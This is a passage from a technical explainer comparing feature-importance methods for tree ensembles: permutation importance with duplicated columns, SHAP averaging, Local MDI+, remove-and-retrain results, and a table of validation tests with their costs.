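Paillard and colleagues' analysis of permutation importance assumes that every combination of feature values can occur, which is false when one feature is an exact copy of another. Suppose one model uses A and another uses D, an exact copy of A. Each model has a permutation importance of 0.0288 for the column it uses, so averaging the scores across the models gives A and D 0.0144 each. A model that combines the two uses both columns equally, but its scores are only 0.0072 each, and a hospital using the combined model needs these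 lower scores.

For interventional SHAP with the same background data and output scale, averaging the models' signed values gives exactly the combined model's values, but averaging their global rankings may not give the combined model's ranking. If a feature has a SHAP value of +0.10 in one model and −0.10 in another, its value in the combined model is zero, while the average of the absolute values is still 0.10.

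### Local MDI+ as a further check

*Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) uses the splits inside the trees to explain individual predictions. It turns each split into a column that records whether a row went left, went right or never reached that split. A linear regression of the outcome on these columns gives the same predictions as the decision tree. Local MDI+ adds the original features, includes the rows that the tree did not see in training and fits a regression that penalizes large coefficients. A feature's score for a row is the sum of its terms in this regression, averaged over the trees.

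Local MDI+ fits a regression on the forest's splits to predict the outcome rather than the forest's output, so it explains a new model. If SHAP and LIME rank a feature first but Local MDI+ ranks it low, the forest may still rely on that feature. This disagreement suggests that the feature's splits don't predict the outcome well, perhaps because they fitted noise. Permutation importance on held-out patients can detect this for the whole model, but Local MDI+ scores features for each patient and doesn't need that patient's outcome.

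Liang and colleagues compared the methods with remove-and-retrain on 12 data sets. For each training row, they kept the top-ranked features and replaced the others with averages, then trained a new forest and tested it on complete rows. With 10% of features kept, Local MDI+ ranked best of four methods, with an average rank of 1.25, compared with 2.17 for LIME and 2.83 for TreeSHAP. Local MDI+ also selected the most consistent features across five forests trained with different seeds.

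The retraining scores partly reflect a mismatch between the training rows, where many values were averages, and the test rows, which were complete. On one full data set, the forest trained on TreeSHAP's top 10% of features did worse than predicting the average for everyone. On another, Local MDI+'s score fell from 0.83 to 0.76 when the share of features kept rose from 10% to 30%, although more features should provide more information. The test is evidence that Local MDI+ finds predictive features, but it can't show that SHAP misdescribed the original forest.

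### What each test can overturn, and its cost

| Test | Claim it can overturn | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion or shifting | This model's output depends most on the top-ranked features | No training, a few extra predictions per row and feature |
| Leave-one-out | The feature adds information that the other columns lack | One new model per feature |
| Remove-and-retrain, global ranking | The top-ranked features carry information that the rest can't replace | One new model for each number of features removed |
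| Retraining with new seeds or samples | Another training run would give the same ranking | 20 to 50 models in the freight and breast cancer studies, each with its own explanations |
| Local MDI+ | The forest's splits on the feature help predict the outcome | One regression per tree, then 0.01 to 0.05 seconds per row for typical forests of 100 trees |

The number of model fits multiplies when analysts combine tests. Computing leave-one-out importance for ten models, 50 proteins and five rounds of cross-validation, as in the UK Biobank analysis, takes about 2,500 extra fits if the analyst retrains every model.

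Only deletion and shifting can show that a ranking the methods agree on is wrong about the fitted model. Suppose the three-input model uses A, and the table also contains an exact copy of A that the model ignores. SHAP, LIME and permutation importance with absolute error all rank A first, but leave-one-out gives A zero importance because the retrained model can use the copy. The ranking is still right about the original model, because its predictions depend on A and not on the copy.
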